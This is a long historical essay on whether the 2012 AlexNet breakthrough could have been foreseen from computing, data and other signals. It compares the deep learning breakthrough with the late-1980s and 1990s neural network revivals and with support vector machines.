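# Which signals before 2012 distinguished the deep learning breakthrough from earlier neural network revivals

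## What changed in 2012, and what would count as seeing it coming?

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units, and it learns the strengths of the connections from examples. Researchers have built such programs since the late 1950s, and enthusiasm for them has come in waves. Waves from about 1986 to 1991 and from about 1991 to 1998 both ended without neural networks displacing their main rivals. In October 2012, a neural network now called AlexNet won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. Within about two years, most leading work in computer vision, the field that tries to get computers to recognise what is in a picture, had switched to the same kind of network.

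Five kinds of evidence might have helped somebody see the breakthrough coming at the end of 2011: cheaper computing, larger datasets, success in speech recognition, competition results, and hiring and funding. Some of these had also been present during the earlier waves, which makes it harder to say whether anyone could have predicted this one.

### How a neural network learns, and what it competed with

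Each unit in a neural network takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function: y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). In AlexNet, f was max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. For a picture, the first layer takes in the red, green and blue values of every pixel, and the last layer outputs one score per category. The network recognizes a leopard using its weights, not a rule that someone wrote.

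The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are useless. Backpropagation improves the weights. Hsu explains in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (2025), a short history from the Computer History Museum, that it takes the difference between the network's output and the desired output and adjusts the weights layer by layer, from the output back to the input. Each weight changes by the rule w ← w − ε · ∂E/∂w, where E is the error on the current examples, ∂E/∂w is how fast the error grows as that weight grows, and ε is a small step size. The chain rule of calculus lets the program reuse the derivatives from one layer to compute those for the layer before, so one backward sweep covers every weight. Testing a small change to one weight at a time would take a separate run for each of AlexNet's 60 million weights.

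Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published the method for training multilayer networks in 1986, though others had found it earlier. The core of AlexNet's learning procedure was therefore 26 years old in 2012, so it cannot by itself explain why 2012 went differently from 1988.

A convolutional network applies the same small learned filters across the whole image, on the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere. This greatly reduces the number of weights. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it needs 363 weights per filter and about 35,000 in total. If each of that layer's 290,400 units had its own connection to each of the 150,528 input values, the layer would need about 44 billion. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*,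 the paper that describes AlexNet, argue that such networks are easier to train than ordinary ones with layers of similar size, and that the best accuracy they could reach is probably only slightly lower. This idea was old too. Yann LeCun had used backpropagation in convolutional networks to read handwritten digits in the late 1980s.

The main rival in 2012 was hand-designed features, where engineers decided what to measure in an image and a separate classifier learned what to do with the measurements. One example is the University of Oxford's entry in the 2012 contest, which its own team called conventional. The program cut the image into small overlapping patches at several scales. For each patch it computed colour statistics and a SIFT descriptor, which is roughly a tally of which way the edges run. For each of these two kinds of measurement, it then summarised all the patches in a Fisher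 vector, a list of about 135,000 numbers that records how the patches, taken together, differ from a statistical model of typical patches. The program joined the two lists end to end, and for each category a linear classifier learned how to weigh the numbers to separate that category from everything else.

Both camps therefore used machine learning. In the Oxford system, the category labels affected only the last step, while in a convolutional network they shape every layer, including the filters applied to the raw pixels.

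### The contest and the result

A group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University built ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 it was the basis of a yearly contest on 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog and household objects, with about 1.2 million labelled images for training. Under the rules in ImageNet (2012), teams then had to label 100,000 new photographs whose labels the organisers kept secret. A system could make five guesses per photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which none of the five matched the official label. Each photograph had only one official label but might show several things, so allowing a single guess would have penalised systems for naming something that was really there. Random guessing would have produced a top-5 error of 99.5%.

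The deadline was 30 September 2012. The teams got preliminary results on 8 October, met at a workshop in Florence on 12 October, and saw the full results a day later. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton, all from the University of Toronto, had entered as SuperVision. Their top-5 error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo.

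In the official ImageNet results, Toronto's error rate was almost eleven percentage points lower than any other team's. All the other teams in the classification task used hand-designed features, and the best four of them were within three and a half points of one another. Oxford's best entry had an error rate of 27.0%, the best from Xerox's European research centre and the French institute INRIA had 27.1%, and the University of Amsterdam's best had 29.6%.

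Luck in the choice of test photographs can't explain that. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the organisers' history of the contest, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) repeatedly resampled the test images to estimate how much each score could vary. Even for the slightly weaker of Toronto's two results, the 99.9% confidence interval was 16.0% to 16.8%, against 25.7% to 26.7% for Tokyo. An analysis by ImageNet found Toronto ahead of Tokyo on nearly all categories, so the lead did not come from a few easy ones. Toronto also won the harder task of locating the object in the picture, though its advantage over Oxford there was not consistent on the 239 categories whose objects were hardest to locate.

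AlexNet had five convolutional layers followed by three in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before. It had 650,000 units and 60 million weights. Krizhevsky trained it on two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics cards sold for video games, in a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so he split the network across the two and let them exchange data only at certain layers. Training one network took five to six days and went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times. The winning entry averaged the outputs of seven networks, and by Hsu's account Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining before he had something that beat the competition.

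The parts of AlexNet's design date from different years, which matters for judging whether anyone could have foreseen it. The max(0, x) function, which Nair and Hinton had published on in 2010, made training several times faster than the older S-shaped functions did. In one comparison on small images, a network using it reached the same training error six times faster. Dropout, introduced in a paper in July 2012, switches off a random half of the units in certain layers each time the network sees an example, which stops the units from relying too heavily on one another. Krizhevsky and his co-authors report that without dropout the network overfitted substantially, meaning that it fitted the training pictures well and did worse on new ones. At the end of 2011, a very well-informed outsider could have known about nearly every part of AlexNet except dropout.

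### Why some accounts give 16.4%

Sources give two figures for AlexNet's error, and both are correct. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), for example, lists 16.4% in its table of winners. The figures belong to different entries from the same team, only one of which used labelled images from outside the contest.

| System | Images beyond the contest's own | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
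| One AlexNet | None | 18.2% |
| Five networks averaged | None | 16.4% |
| One larger network, trained first on all of ImageNet | 15 million images in 22,000 categories | 16.6% |
| The five networks plus two trained first on all of ImageNet | Same | 15.3% |
| Runner-up (Tokyo) | None | 26.2% |

The 15.3% entry won, but 16.4% is the fairer number for comparing methods because the runner-up, Tokyo, used only the supplied images. Russakovsky and colleagues use 16.4% for that reason when they chart progress from year to year. The choice matters little here, since the lead is just under eleven percentage points with the first figure and just under ten with the second. Even a single network, with no averaging and no extra data, would have beaten Tokyo's weighted combination of several classifiers by eight points.

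### A jump on one benchmark, or the replacement of a field's methods

Predicting the deep learning breakthrough in 2011 could have meant predicting that a neural network would soon beat the best score on one benchmark by a wide margin, or that neural networks would replace hand-designed features across computer vision. The replacement was more important, and it did not follow automatically from the benchmark result.

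People who saw the result first-hand treated these as separate matters. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) reports that participants at the Florence workshop vigorously debated what the result meant, and that the central issue was whether it would carry over to object detection. Detection means finding and outlining every car or chair in a scene, and the field measured it on PASCAL VOC, an older and much smaller benchmark. The doubters had a decent argument, because AlexNet had learned from more than a million labelled images and most vision tasks had nothing close to that. On smaller datasets, the review *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) recalls, convolutional networks had lost to deformable part models, hand-designed systems that represent an object as a set of movable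 parts. One could reasonably have accepted the October result in full and still expected neural networks to win only on very large datasets.

Girshick and colleagues settled the point thirteen months later. They trained a copy of AlexNet on the ImageNet contest data, then continued training it on the much smaller set of PASCAL images, so that what it had learned from the first set carried over to the second. On the 2010 version of PASCAL, deformable part models scored 33.4% (higher is better) and the new system scored 53.7%. An earlier system that examined the same candidate regions of each image, but described them with hand-designed features, scored 35.1%. The network scored 50.2% before a final step that adjusted the outlines, so most of the gain came from replacing hand-designed features with learned ones.

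In the ImageNet contest the change was faster still. Russakovsky and colleagues count 24 teams in 2013, more than in the three previous years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. The winner of that year's detection task, however, still relied on hand-designed colour descriptors and used a convolutional network only to rescore the results. In 2014 almost all of the 36 teams used deep convolutional networks, and the best error on the supplied data fell to 6.7%. By March 2014 *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014) had combined features from an existing network with simple classifiers and found them competitive with highly tuned specialist systems on a range of recognition tasks. It concluded that such networks should now be "the primary candidate in essentially any visual recognition task".

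In a 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton put the switch at "the next year or two", which fits these dates for leading work. Most of the literature took longer. *Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) reports a language model's classification of about 19,000 vision papers by the methods their abstracts relied on. The share using hand-designed features fell from 45% in 2010 to 1% in 2019, while the share using deep convolutional networks rose from zero to about 79%. It is therefore reasonable to date the jump to October 2012 and the replacement to between late 2013 and the end of 2014, though some papers kept using the older methods after that.

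The replacement may not have been a simple victory. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) argues that the rise of a method also changes how a field judges methods. On this account, the 2012 result moved researchers towards neural networks and also towards testing everything with plenty of data and computing power, the conditions in which neural networks do best. If that is right, a forecaster in 2011 had to predict a change in how methods were judged as well as a change in the scores. This is a fair point and another reason to keep the two outcomes separate, but it probably explains less than half of what happened. Hand-designed features also lost on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with little data that the researchers who favoured those features had used themselves.

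### The rules of the test

*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025), a study of more than 5,000 machine learning careers, describes the shift to deep learning as largely unanticipated by the mainstream of the field. The shift may still have been foreseeable, since people can miss things that are in plain view. But people also remember warnings that nobody could have recognized at the time, so a test of foreseeability needs rules that guard against both mistakes.

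Evidence counts if it dates from 31 December 2011 or earlier. Evidence from January to September 2012 is worth reporting but is labelled "late", because some of it was very close to the breakthrough itself. For example, someone who read the dropout paper in July 2012 and expected a strong neural network entry that autumn would have deserved some credit, but only for a forecast three months ahead. Sources written after 2012 can be used to establish earlier facts, but later interpretations of those facts do not count as evidence from the time.

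This last rule is hard to keep. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues tried to avoid hindsight by making the language model quote the words in each abstract that supported its judgement, but they concede that this reduces the problem without removing it. They also admit that they chose their cases because the shifts were already famous. Anyone who studies only 2012 has the same problem, because almost anything that was true in 2011 can look like a cause.

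The remedy is to check each signal at three dates: 1988, during the late-1980s revival; 1995, during the 1990s revival; and the end of 2011. Convolutional networks were heavily used during the 1990s revival, but Girshick and colleagues recall that they later went out of fashion with the rise of support vector machines, a rival kind of classifier. We then ask four questions about each signal.

Each signal should be compared across all three dates, preferably as a quantity in the same units. If no such quantity is available, the description should be specific enough to be wrong. "Computing was getting cheaper" does not qualify, because it was true throughout.

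A useful signal must have been available to observers at the time. Sutskever persuaded Krizhevsky to try a convolutional network on ImageNet in 2011, before the cut-off. In hindsight this may be the most informative fact of that year, but only a small circle in Toronto could have used it. Even a public signal can be detected too late. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues looked for the moment when abstracts began to dispute the need for hand-designed features, and their method detected it in the first quarter of 2013, one quarter after AlexNet. The literature may have given an earlier warning that the method could not detect, because it needs an initial stretch of ordinary quarters for comparison. In their parallel study of language processing, the stretches they tried covered the first two to three years of data. A three-year stretch in vision would run to December 2012, so the earliest possible detection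 would be in early 2013.

Faster chips and bigger datasets are available to everybody. The Amsterdam team that won the 2011 ImageNet task of locating objects, for example, had trained its support vector machine on a graphics chip. Such general improvements count in favour of neural networks only if there is some reason to think that neural networks would gain more from them than the alternatives would. Dotan and Milli illustrate such a reason with two curves of performance against the amount of data, in which one method is better when data are scarce and the other overtakes it when data are plentiful. An observer who knew that the curves crossed could expect a growing dataset to favour the second method. The vision researchers who remembered the victories of deformable part models were more or less in the position of someone who had seen only the left-hand side of the graph and would have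 drawn the opposite conclusion.

Another test is whether the signal pointed to vision. A success in speech or handwriting shows that neural networks can work on some tasks. How strongly it suggests they can recognize a thousand kinds of object in photographs depends on what the tasks have in common, and somebody has to make that argument. A signal may also be better evidence for one of the two outcomes than for the other. A fast chip and a million labelled photographs bear mostly on whether a network could make a jump on ImageNet. To expect networks to replace other methods across vision, a forecaster also needed some sign that what a network learns on one task is useful on another.

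A signal that was equally strong in 1988, 1995 and 2011 fails the test, however impressive it looked in 2011. Suppose an observer takes an influx of students and money into neural networks as a sign that the networks are about to take over computer vision. If that influx occurred at all three dates, the observer would have predicted a takeover each time and been right once. Someone who predicted a takeover at every revival, without looking at students or money, would have had the same record. The signal's likelihood ratio (how much more often it appears before real breakthroughs than before failed revivals) is then one, so learning of the signal should not change a forecast.

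It is just as easy to make the opposite error and credit a signal only because it was higher in 2011 than in 1988 or 1995. Anything that grows steadily, such as the number of digital cameras in the world, would separate the success from the two failures in this way. A higher value in 2011 therefore gets full credit only if an observer had some reason, before the cut-off, to say how high was high enough.

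## What were the neural network revivals of the late 1980s and 1990s, and how did they end?

The late-1980s revival began when researchers found an answer to an old objection. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, with money from the US military, designed an image recognition machine called the Mark I Perceptron. *Between the Booms*, a Communications of the ACM column on the history of artificial intelligence, reports that it had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. In a 1969 book, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with only one layer of weights cannot learn certain simple patterns. The usual example is "exclusive or", where the output should be on if exactly one of two inputs is on. If you draw the four possible inputs as the corners of a square, the two that should turn the output on are at opposite corners. One unit can only divide the square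 with a single straight line, and no straight line separates those two corners from the other two.

A middle layer gets round this, because two lines can mark off a strip that contains both of the correct corners. It was difficult to train because the examples include the correct final output but not the correct outputs for the middle units. Backpropagation solved this problem, and the old objection lost most of its force after Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams's 1986 *Nature* paper. Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) describes the episode as a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later.

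Most artificial intelligence research of the time used rules and symbols that people wrote by hand. *Deep Nets* (Yuille and Liu, 2018), an opinion paper by two vision researchers, attributes part of the neural network revival to disappointment with that approach, which had been oversold. Papert himself conceded, in The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child*, that neural networks had taken over as the favourite child of computing. That disappointment was a reason to look for an alternative, but hardly evidence that neural networks were the right one.

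In June 1987 about 2,000 people attended the first international conference on neural networks held by the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, in San Diego. About 750 attended a second meeting in Denver that November.

### The DARPA study

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, wanted to know whether the excitement about neural networks was justified. It asked for position papers, received almost 300, and then paid for a national study, which ran from October 1987 to February 1988. The study's panels heard about 250 presentations. They had to identify possible military uses, establish what the technology could already do, and plan a five-year programme. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) reports the results.

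Bernard Widrow of Stanford University, who had been training simple networks since the early 1960s, directed the study, and many of the panel members were well-known advocates of the field. Their support for the field makes the report's lukewarm passages more credible than its enthusiastic ones.

The physicist Richard Feynman gave the panels three questions, which they kept repeating: what good are neural networks, how do you know, and what other techniques could do the same job and how well do they work? On the last question, the applications panel concluded that researchers had made few rigorous efforts to compare neural networks with other methods, or even with one another. For example, a program from the company Nestor recognised about 2,500 handwritten Japanese characters with more than 92% accuracy. The report compares this only with the number of characters that an average Japanese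 reader knows, when a comparison with another character recognition program would have been more useful.

The panels heard about 77 applications, 31 of them in vision, more than in any other area. They picked 11 for closer review and counted four of these as in use.

| System | What it did | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive channel equaliser | Stabilised voice signals on long-distance telephone lines | A single unit |
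| Intel's word recogniser | Recognised words from a small vocabulary, for one trained speaker at a time | Compared each word with stored templates |
| GTE's process monitor | Watched a light-bulb production line for faults | One layer of weights, which computes much the same thing as linear regression |
| Nestor's risk analysis | Judged loan applications | A trained network of Nestor's own type, the "reduced Coulomb energy" model |

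Even four is too high a count, because GTE's own contribution to the report describes the process monitor as still under development, with installation due in 1988. None of the four relied on backpropagation, according to their developers' descriptions. The equaliser was used in virtually all long-distance telephone systems, but it was a single unit, the kind of network that Minsky and Papert had criticised. These products were therefore not evidence for the new multilayer networks.

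Jasper Lupo, the DARPA official who commissioned the study, wrote in the foreword that he personally expected neural networks to be the next major advance in computing. The panels were more cautious. They expected neural networks to find a niche, but thought them highly unlikely to replace conventional data processing or programs based on expert knowledge. They also warned that without better hardware the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness", meaning a return to the lean years of 1960 to 1980. It is hard to know how much weight to give this warning, because it came from people who wanted the hardware, and the applications they had reviewed were well within the capacity of existing machines.

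The report explains surprisingly well what would make vision hard, using the example of a program that has to find a cat in a backyard. With conventional methods, engineers analyse the images, devise a procedure for finding cats, and start again if the customer then wants to find a mouse. A neural network could in principle learn either animal from examples. People made much the same case for learned features after 2012. But MIT Lincoln Laboratory declined to conclude that neural networks would save labour, because nobody knew how training time would grow on large problems, and because designing the network might take as much work as designing the procedure.

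The applications panel also worked out why an ordinary network would struggle with pictures. Suppose every unit in the first layer connects to every point of a 100-by-100 image, and the network has to learn that a letter T is still a T after it moves sideways. The wiring doesn't indicate which points are neighbours. There are 10,000! ways to rearrange the points (10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998 and so on down to 1, a number with more than 35,000 digits). Only 10,000 of these slide the whole picture, if whatever leaves one edge comes back at the opposite edge. The network would have to learn from examples which rearrangements to ignore, and the panel thought this could easily take longer than the life of the universe.

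DARPA's 1988 study pointed to the neocognitron, a network by the Japanese researcher Kunihiko Fukushima, as a better prospect. Like a convolutional network, it applies the same weights across the whole image. DARPA's advisers therefore identified the right kind of design for vision 24 years before AlexNet, though they thought it was too early to say whether it would work.

### Two experiments from the time

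Two of the demonstrations in the report included a comparison with a rival method, so readers can check how good the evidence was.

Paul Gorman of Allied-Signal and Terrence Sejnowski of Johns Hopkins University trained a network to tell an undersea mine from a rock by its sonar echo. A diver with a sonar gun collected about 100 echoes each from one mine and one rock of similar shape, both about five feet long and lying on a sandy sea floor. Gorman and Sejnowski reduced each echo to 60 numbers for the energy in different frequency bands. The network had 60 inputs, a middle layer of up to 24 units, and two outputs, for "mine" and "rock".

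They trained it on 104 echoes, going through the set 300 times, and tested it on the other 104. With 12 units in the middle layer, it classified 99.8% of the training echoes and 90.4% of the test echoes correctly, averaged over ten runs from different random starting weights. Without the middle layer, which backpropagation had made trainable, it classified only 73.1% of the test echoes correctly.

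The rival was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new echo the label of the most similar echo it has stored. It scored about 82%, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory presents this as a clear win for the network. But *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the notes Scott Fahlman maintained for users of the data, reports that the 90.4% came from a split that Gorman and Sejnowski had arranged so that the training and test sets both covered the full range of viewing angles. When they divided the echoes at random, the same network scored 84.7%, even though it had 192 training echoes instead of 104. The nearest-neighbour score was 82.7% on the whole set of 208. The random split is probably the fairer comparison, and by that measure the network's advantage was two percentage points, or about four echoes.

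The claim that the network also beat trained human listeners is even weaker, because it rests on one person, who got 84% on the test echoes. Three listeners who each heard 100 echoes drawn from the full set scored between 88% and 97%, although they may have used information in the raw sound that the network never received. The experiment used only one mine and one rock, so it could not show whether the network would recognise a different mine.

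The vowel classifier came from Lincoln Laboratory itself. In *Neural Net and Traditional Classifiers*, Huang and Lippmann trained several classifiers to identify which of ten vowels a speaker had said. The data came from 67 men, women and children saying words such as "heed", "hid" and "head", with 338 examples for training and another 333 for testing. The input was just two numbers, the first and second formants, which are frequencies where a vowel's energy is concentrated.

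In one comparison, all the classifiers had similar error rates, but the network trained with backpropagation needed more than 50,000 presentations of the training examples to reach its rate. A network that first grouped the examples without using their labels needed fewer than 50 labelled examples. On artificial problems with complicated boundaries between the classes, backpropagation took over 100,000 presentations and sometimes had still not separated the regions after 250,000. Lee and Lippmann found much the same when they compared eight neural and conventional classifiers on two speech tasks and two artificial ones. The error rates were statistically equivalent on almost every task, but memory and training time differed by orders of magnitude.

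A tie between a neural network and other classifiers on ready-made features shows little about how well the network can learn its own features, which is what mattered in 2012. The vowel task used two measurements that phoneticians already knew to be the important ones, so the network had nothing to learn about what to measure. The sonar task gave it more to work with, but those 60 numbers were also the product of earlier processing. This limitation is easier to see now, and a sensible person in 1988 would have concluded from these results that a neural network was another decent classifier, and a slow one to train.

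### Reading cheques

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, applied neural networks to a task much closer to raw pixels. From the mid-1980s its researchers worked on handwritten digits supplied by the US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read ZIP codes. Digits suited the computers of the time because there are only ten of them, each fits in a small image, and the mail provides plenty of examples. The group used convolutional networks and also worked on special chips for them.

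Banks had a similar problem with cheques, but reading the amount is harder than reading single digits because people write digits that touch or overlap, and the program has to determine where one ends and the next begins. The Bell Labs system tried many ways of splitting the handwriting into pieces, scored the pieces with a convolutional network, and chose the sequence with the best total score. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio were among its creators. Communications of the ACM reports that, after successful field trials, the manufacturer NCR built the technology into its commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996.

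In 1998, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues compared many techniques on a standard set of handwritten digits in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*. They argued that a network with the right structure could learn to classify characters "with minimal preprocessing". The approach that succeeded in 2012 had therefore been published 14 years earlier and used in a commercial product.

Universities were also interested. The Communications of the ACM columnist, a student at Manchester in 1994, recalls the professor there naming neural networks as the most recent of perhaps three "islands of success" in artificial intelligence. Students who arrived a year later learned about them in ordinary courses. A new textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which became the standard one, gave them one of its 27 chapters. The columnist remarks that neural networks looked new to computer scientists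 of the mid-1990s.

It is hard to say when the late-1980s revival ended. The publicity died down in the early 1990s, but research continued, and much of it contributed directly to the handwriting work. Yuille and Liu treat the 1980s and 1990s as a single wave that "slowly ran out of steam".

### Why researchers turned to support vector machines

The method that took over in research came from the same laboratory. Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues at Bell Labs developed the support vector machine in the early 1990s. Like one unit of a neural network, it separates two classes with a straight boundary (a flat surface, if there are more than two inputs). Many different boundaries may separate the same training examples, and the support vector machine picks the one with the widest empty margin on either side. For examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, training means making

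½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

as small as possible, where yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) must be at least 1 − ξᵢ for every example and no ξᵢ may be negative. The width of the margin is 2/‖w‖, so a small first term means a wide margin. Each ξᵢ measures how far one example falls on the wrong side of its margin, and C sets how heavily to penalise this.

A straight boundary cannot solve "exclusive or", so on its own this would have run into Minsky and Papert's objection again. The way out is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are. Training a support vector machine uses the examples only through the products xᵢ·xⱼ, and one can replace these with something else, such as (xᵢ·xⱼ)². With two inputs, squaring gives

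(x·z)² = x₁²z₁² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂ + x₂²z₂²

which is what one would get by first computing x₁², √2x₁x₂ and x₂² for each example and then taking the ordinary product. The machine now has access to x₁x₂ without ever having computed it separately. If the inputs are coded as −1 and +1, x₁x₂ is negative exactly when one input is on and the other is off, so "exclusive or" becomes trivial. Other kernels correspond to enormous or even infinite lists of extra measurements. Kernel methods is the general name for techniques that use this trick.

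Support vector machines had good points that neural networks lacked. Training one minimises a bowl-shaped function, so it finds the best solution for the given data and settings wherever it starts. Backpropagation can reach different solutions depending on the random starting weights, which is why Gorman and Sejnowski ran every experiment ten times. A support vector machine also has few settings, mainly C and the choice of kernel. Someone building a neural network had to choose the number of layers, the number of units in each, the step size and when to stop, with little theory to help. As late as 2003, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt complained of a "confusing plethora" of neural network methods in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*.

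Mathematicians could also prove more about support vector machines than about neural networks. The width of the margin gives a limit on the machine's likely error on new examples, even when each example has a very large number of measurements. This mattered because a typical dataset had only a few hundred or a few thousand examples, which a flexible method can easily memorise.

The main disadvantage of kernel methods was the amount of computation they needed on large datasets. They compare training examples in pairs, so ten times as many examples means about a hundred times as many comparisons. The 104 sonar echoes would need about 11,000 comparisons, while the 1.2 million images of the ImageNet contest would need 1.4 trillion. (Oxford's 2012 entry avoided these comparisons by using a linear classifier.) In 1995 few people had a dataset big enough for this to matter.

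It was reasonable for researchers to switch, because neural networks had often only tied with simpler methods, and when two methods make equally many mistakes, it makes sense to use the one that is easier to train and understand. But fashion can also influence the choice between equally accurate methods. Yuille and Liu think it explains part of the decline, and recall that papers on neural networks were sometimes hard to publish at all. Olazaran goes further and argues that the winner's technical superiority in a scientific controversy is a result of the settlement, and so cannot be its cause. That seems too strong here, since the advantages of a bowl-shaped problem didn't depend on anyone's opinion of them. Still, the field's low reputation outlasted the evidence for it. *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011* (2011), a conference report, noted that researchers had begun to use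 the "once disreputable" word "neural" again.

### Were the revivals false dawns?

Both revivals were false dawns in the sense that interest and results surged, but neural networks did not displace their main rivals within about five years. They had not replaced other classifiers by 1993, and by the early 2000s had lost ground in research to support vector machines.

Neural networks had not disappeared, however, and products gave a rather better impression of them than conferences did. The channel equaliser was already part of the telephone network in 1988. Cheque-reading machines with Bell Labs technology went on sale while researchers were losing interest. In 2003, Simard and colleagues at Microsoft still recommended neural networks for reading documents. Their two most important pieces of advice were to make the training set as large as possible and to use convolutional networks.

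People disagree about whether the revivals ended because neural networks did not work well enough or because the methods were right but came before there was enough data and computing power to show it. Yuille and Liu partly support both views. They call the overall performance of the early waves disappointing, but also say that researchers had developed almost all the basic ideas behind today's networks by the end of the second wave. *La revanche des neurones* (2018), a French social history of the field, connects the later comeback to massive data and greater computing power.

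The "too early" view is easy to doubt, because the supporters of any failed method can say that it only lacked resources. The DARPA panels said so in advance, but they had an interest in saying it, and the applications they saw did not use the full capacity of the machines available. The necessary ideas were not quite all there either, since AlexNet also needed dropout.

The handwriting work is still the best reason to believe that neural networks were held back by a lack of data and computing power rather than by flaws in the methods. Bad methods should have done badly everywhere, while methods that only lacked data and computing power should have done well on problems small enough for what was available at the time. Recognizing handwritten digits was such a problem, and convolutional networks did it well enough to sell. This is limited evidence, because it is only one success and digits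 are much simpler than photographs.

If the old methods were bad, a forecaster in 2011 should have looked for better ways of training networks. But if the methods were good and only lacked enough data and computing power, the forecaster should have checked whether these had become available.

On the "too early" view, the people who went to San Diego in 1987 were right about the method but expected it to succeed too soon. The chip designer Carver Mead told the DARPA panel that people in a field like this are usually too optimistic in the short run and never optimistic enough in the long run. On this view, a signal common to all three dates could be good evidence that neural networks would succeed eventually, but not that they would succeed in the next few years. Both revivals count as failures for a forecast of the next few years, whichever view is right.

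The late-1980s and 1990s revivals may not count as two separate cases, because they shared their main algorithm, many of their researchers and, if the second view is correct, the same shortage of data and computing power. A signal's absence in both 1988 and 1995 is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than two that the signal distinguishes the later breakthrough.

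## Did cheaper computing and GPUs give a warning?

Computing had been getting cheaper since the 1940s, so a forecaster in 2011 could not have learned much from the continued fall in price. But if neural networks lacked only computing power, they were bound to have enough at some point, and a forecaster might have noticed that point approaching.

The usual measure is price-performance, the number of arithmetic operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. The possible signals are how fast it was improving, what level it had reached, and how much computing researchers actually used to train their programs. The last matters because cheap hardware makes no difference if nobody uses it.

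### The pace of improvement

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, compared the prices and speeds of 470 graphics processing units (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. A GPU is the main chip on a graphics card, like the two cards Krizhevsky used to train AlexNet. The performance per dollar of the 470 GPUs doubled every 2.46 years. For ordinary processors (CPUs), Epoch AI cites a long-run estimate of a tenfold improvement every 7.7 years since 1940, or a doubling every 2.32 years. GPUs were therefore improving at about the same pace as CPUs had over the long run, or slightly more slowly.

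Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) got much the same answer in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, which covers 102 GPUs that Nvidia sold for data centres between 2007 and 2025. Speed on 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.67 years, but launch prices doubled about every five years. Speed per dollar therefore grew by 31.3% a year, doubling about every two and a half years (ln 2 / ln 1.313 ≈ 2.5). The newer chips have circuits made specially for neural network arithmetic, so the growth rate probably overstates the pace before 2012.

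Most of these chips came out after 2011, but a forecaster at the time had other estimates. Epoch AI lists one from 2001 by Nordhaus (a doubling every 1.6 years) and one from 2008 by Sandberg and Bostrom (1.7 or 2.3 years, depending on the kind of operation). The pace had been much the same in 1988 and 1995, so as a signal it has a likelihood ratio of about one and should not have changed anybody's forecast.

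These trends also track improvement within one kind of chip, so they miss the one-off gain from moving a program from a CPU to a GPU. Epoch AI excluded cards from before 2006, partly because those cards predate the changes that made GPUs usable for general computing.

### How much computing researchers used

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much arithmetic went into training 123 well-known machine learning systems. The amount doubled every 21.3 months up to 2010 and every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022, excluding a group of exceptionally large systems that began to appear in late 2015.

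Before 2010, the computing used to train models grew about 1.5-fold a year, while a dollar bought about 1.35 times as much computing as the year before. Cheaper hardware therefore accounts for most of the growth, and researchers' spending rose only slightly each year. After 2010, the computing used for training grew more than fourfold a year, but the amount a dollar bought still grew only about 1.3-fold. The rest must have come from bigger budgets, longer training runs and the move to better-suited chips. Much of this extra growth looks like a result of the breakthrough, since people will pay for more computing once they have seen it work.

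Almost certainly no one could have noticed the change by the end of 2011. Sevilla and colleagues' fit to the 19 systems up to the end of 2009 gives a doubling time of 21.3 months (95% confidence interval 16.2 to 31.3). Adding the seven systems from 2010 and 2011 changes it to 19.6 months (15.6 to 25.0), and the second interval lies almost entirely within the first. Two years on the faster trend would have put a typical system about eight times above the old line, but the systems scatter widely around that line, and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two.

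A forecaster would also have had to collect the data first. The earliest analysis of this kind that Sevilla and colleagues cite is from 2018. They chose their systems partly for historical importance, and some work from 2010 looks important because of what happened in 2012.

They still date the start of the deep learning era to 2010 rather than 2012, but for reasons other than the trend line. By then, they argue, researchers were already commonly training large models on GPUs, a few deep networks were highly competitive, and speech researchers were changing their methods. A forecaster could have seen the first two in published papers.

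### What the 1988 study expected

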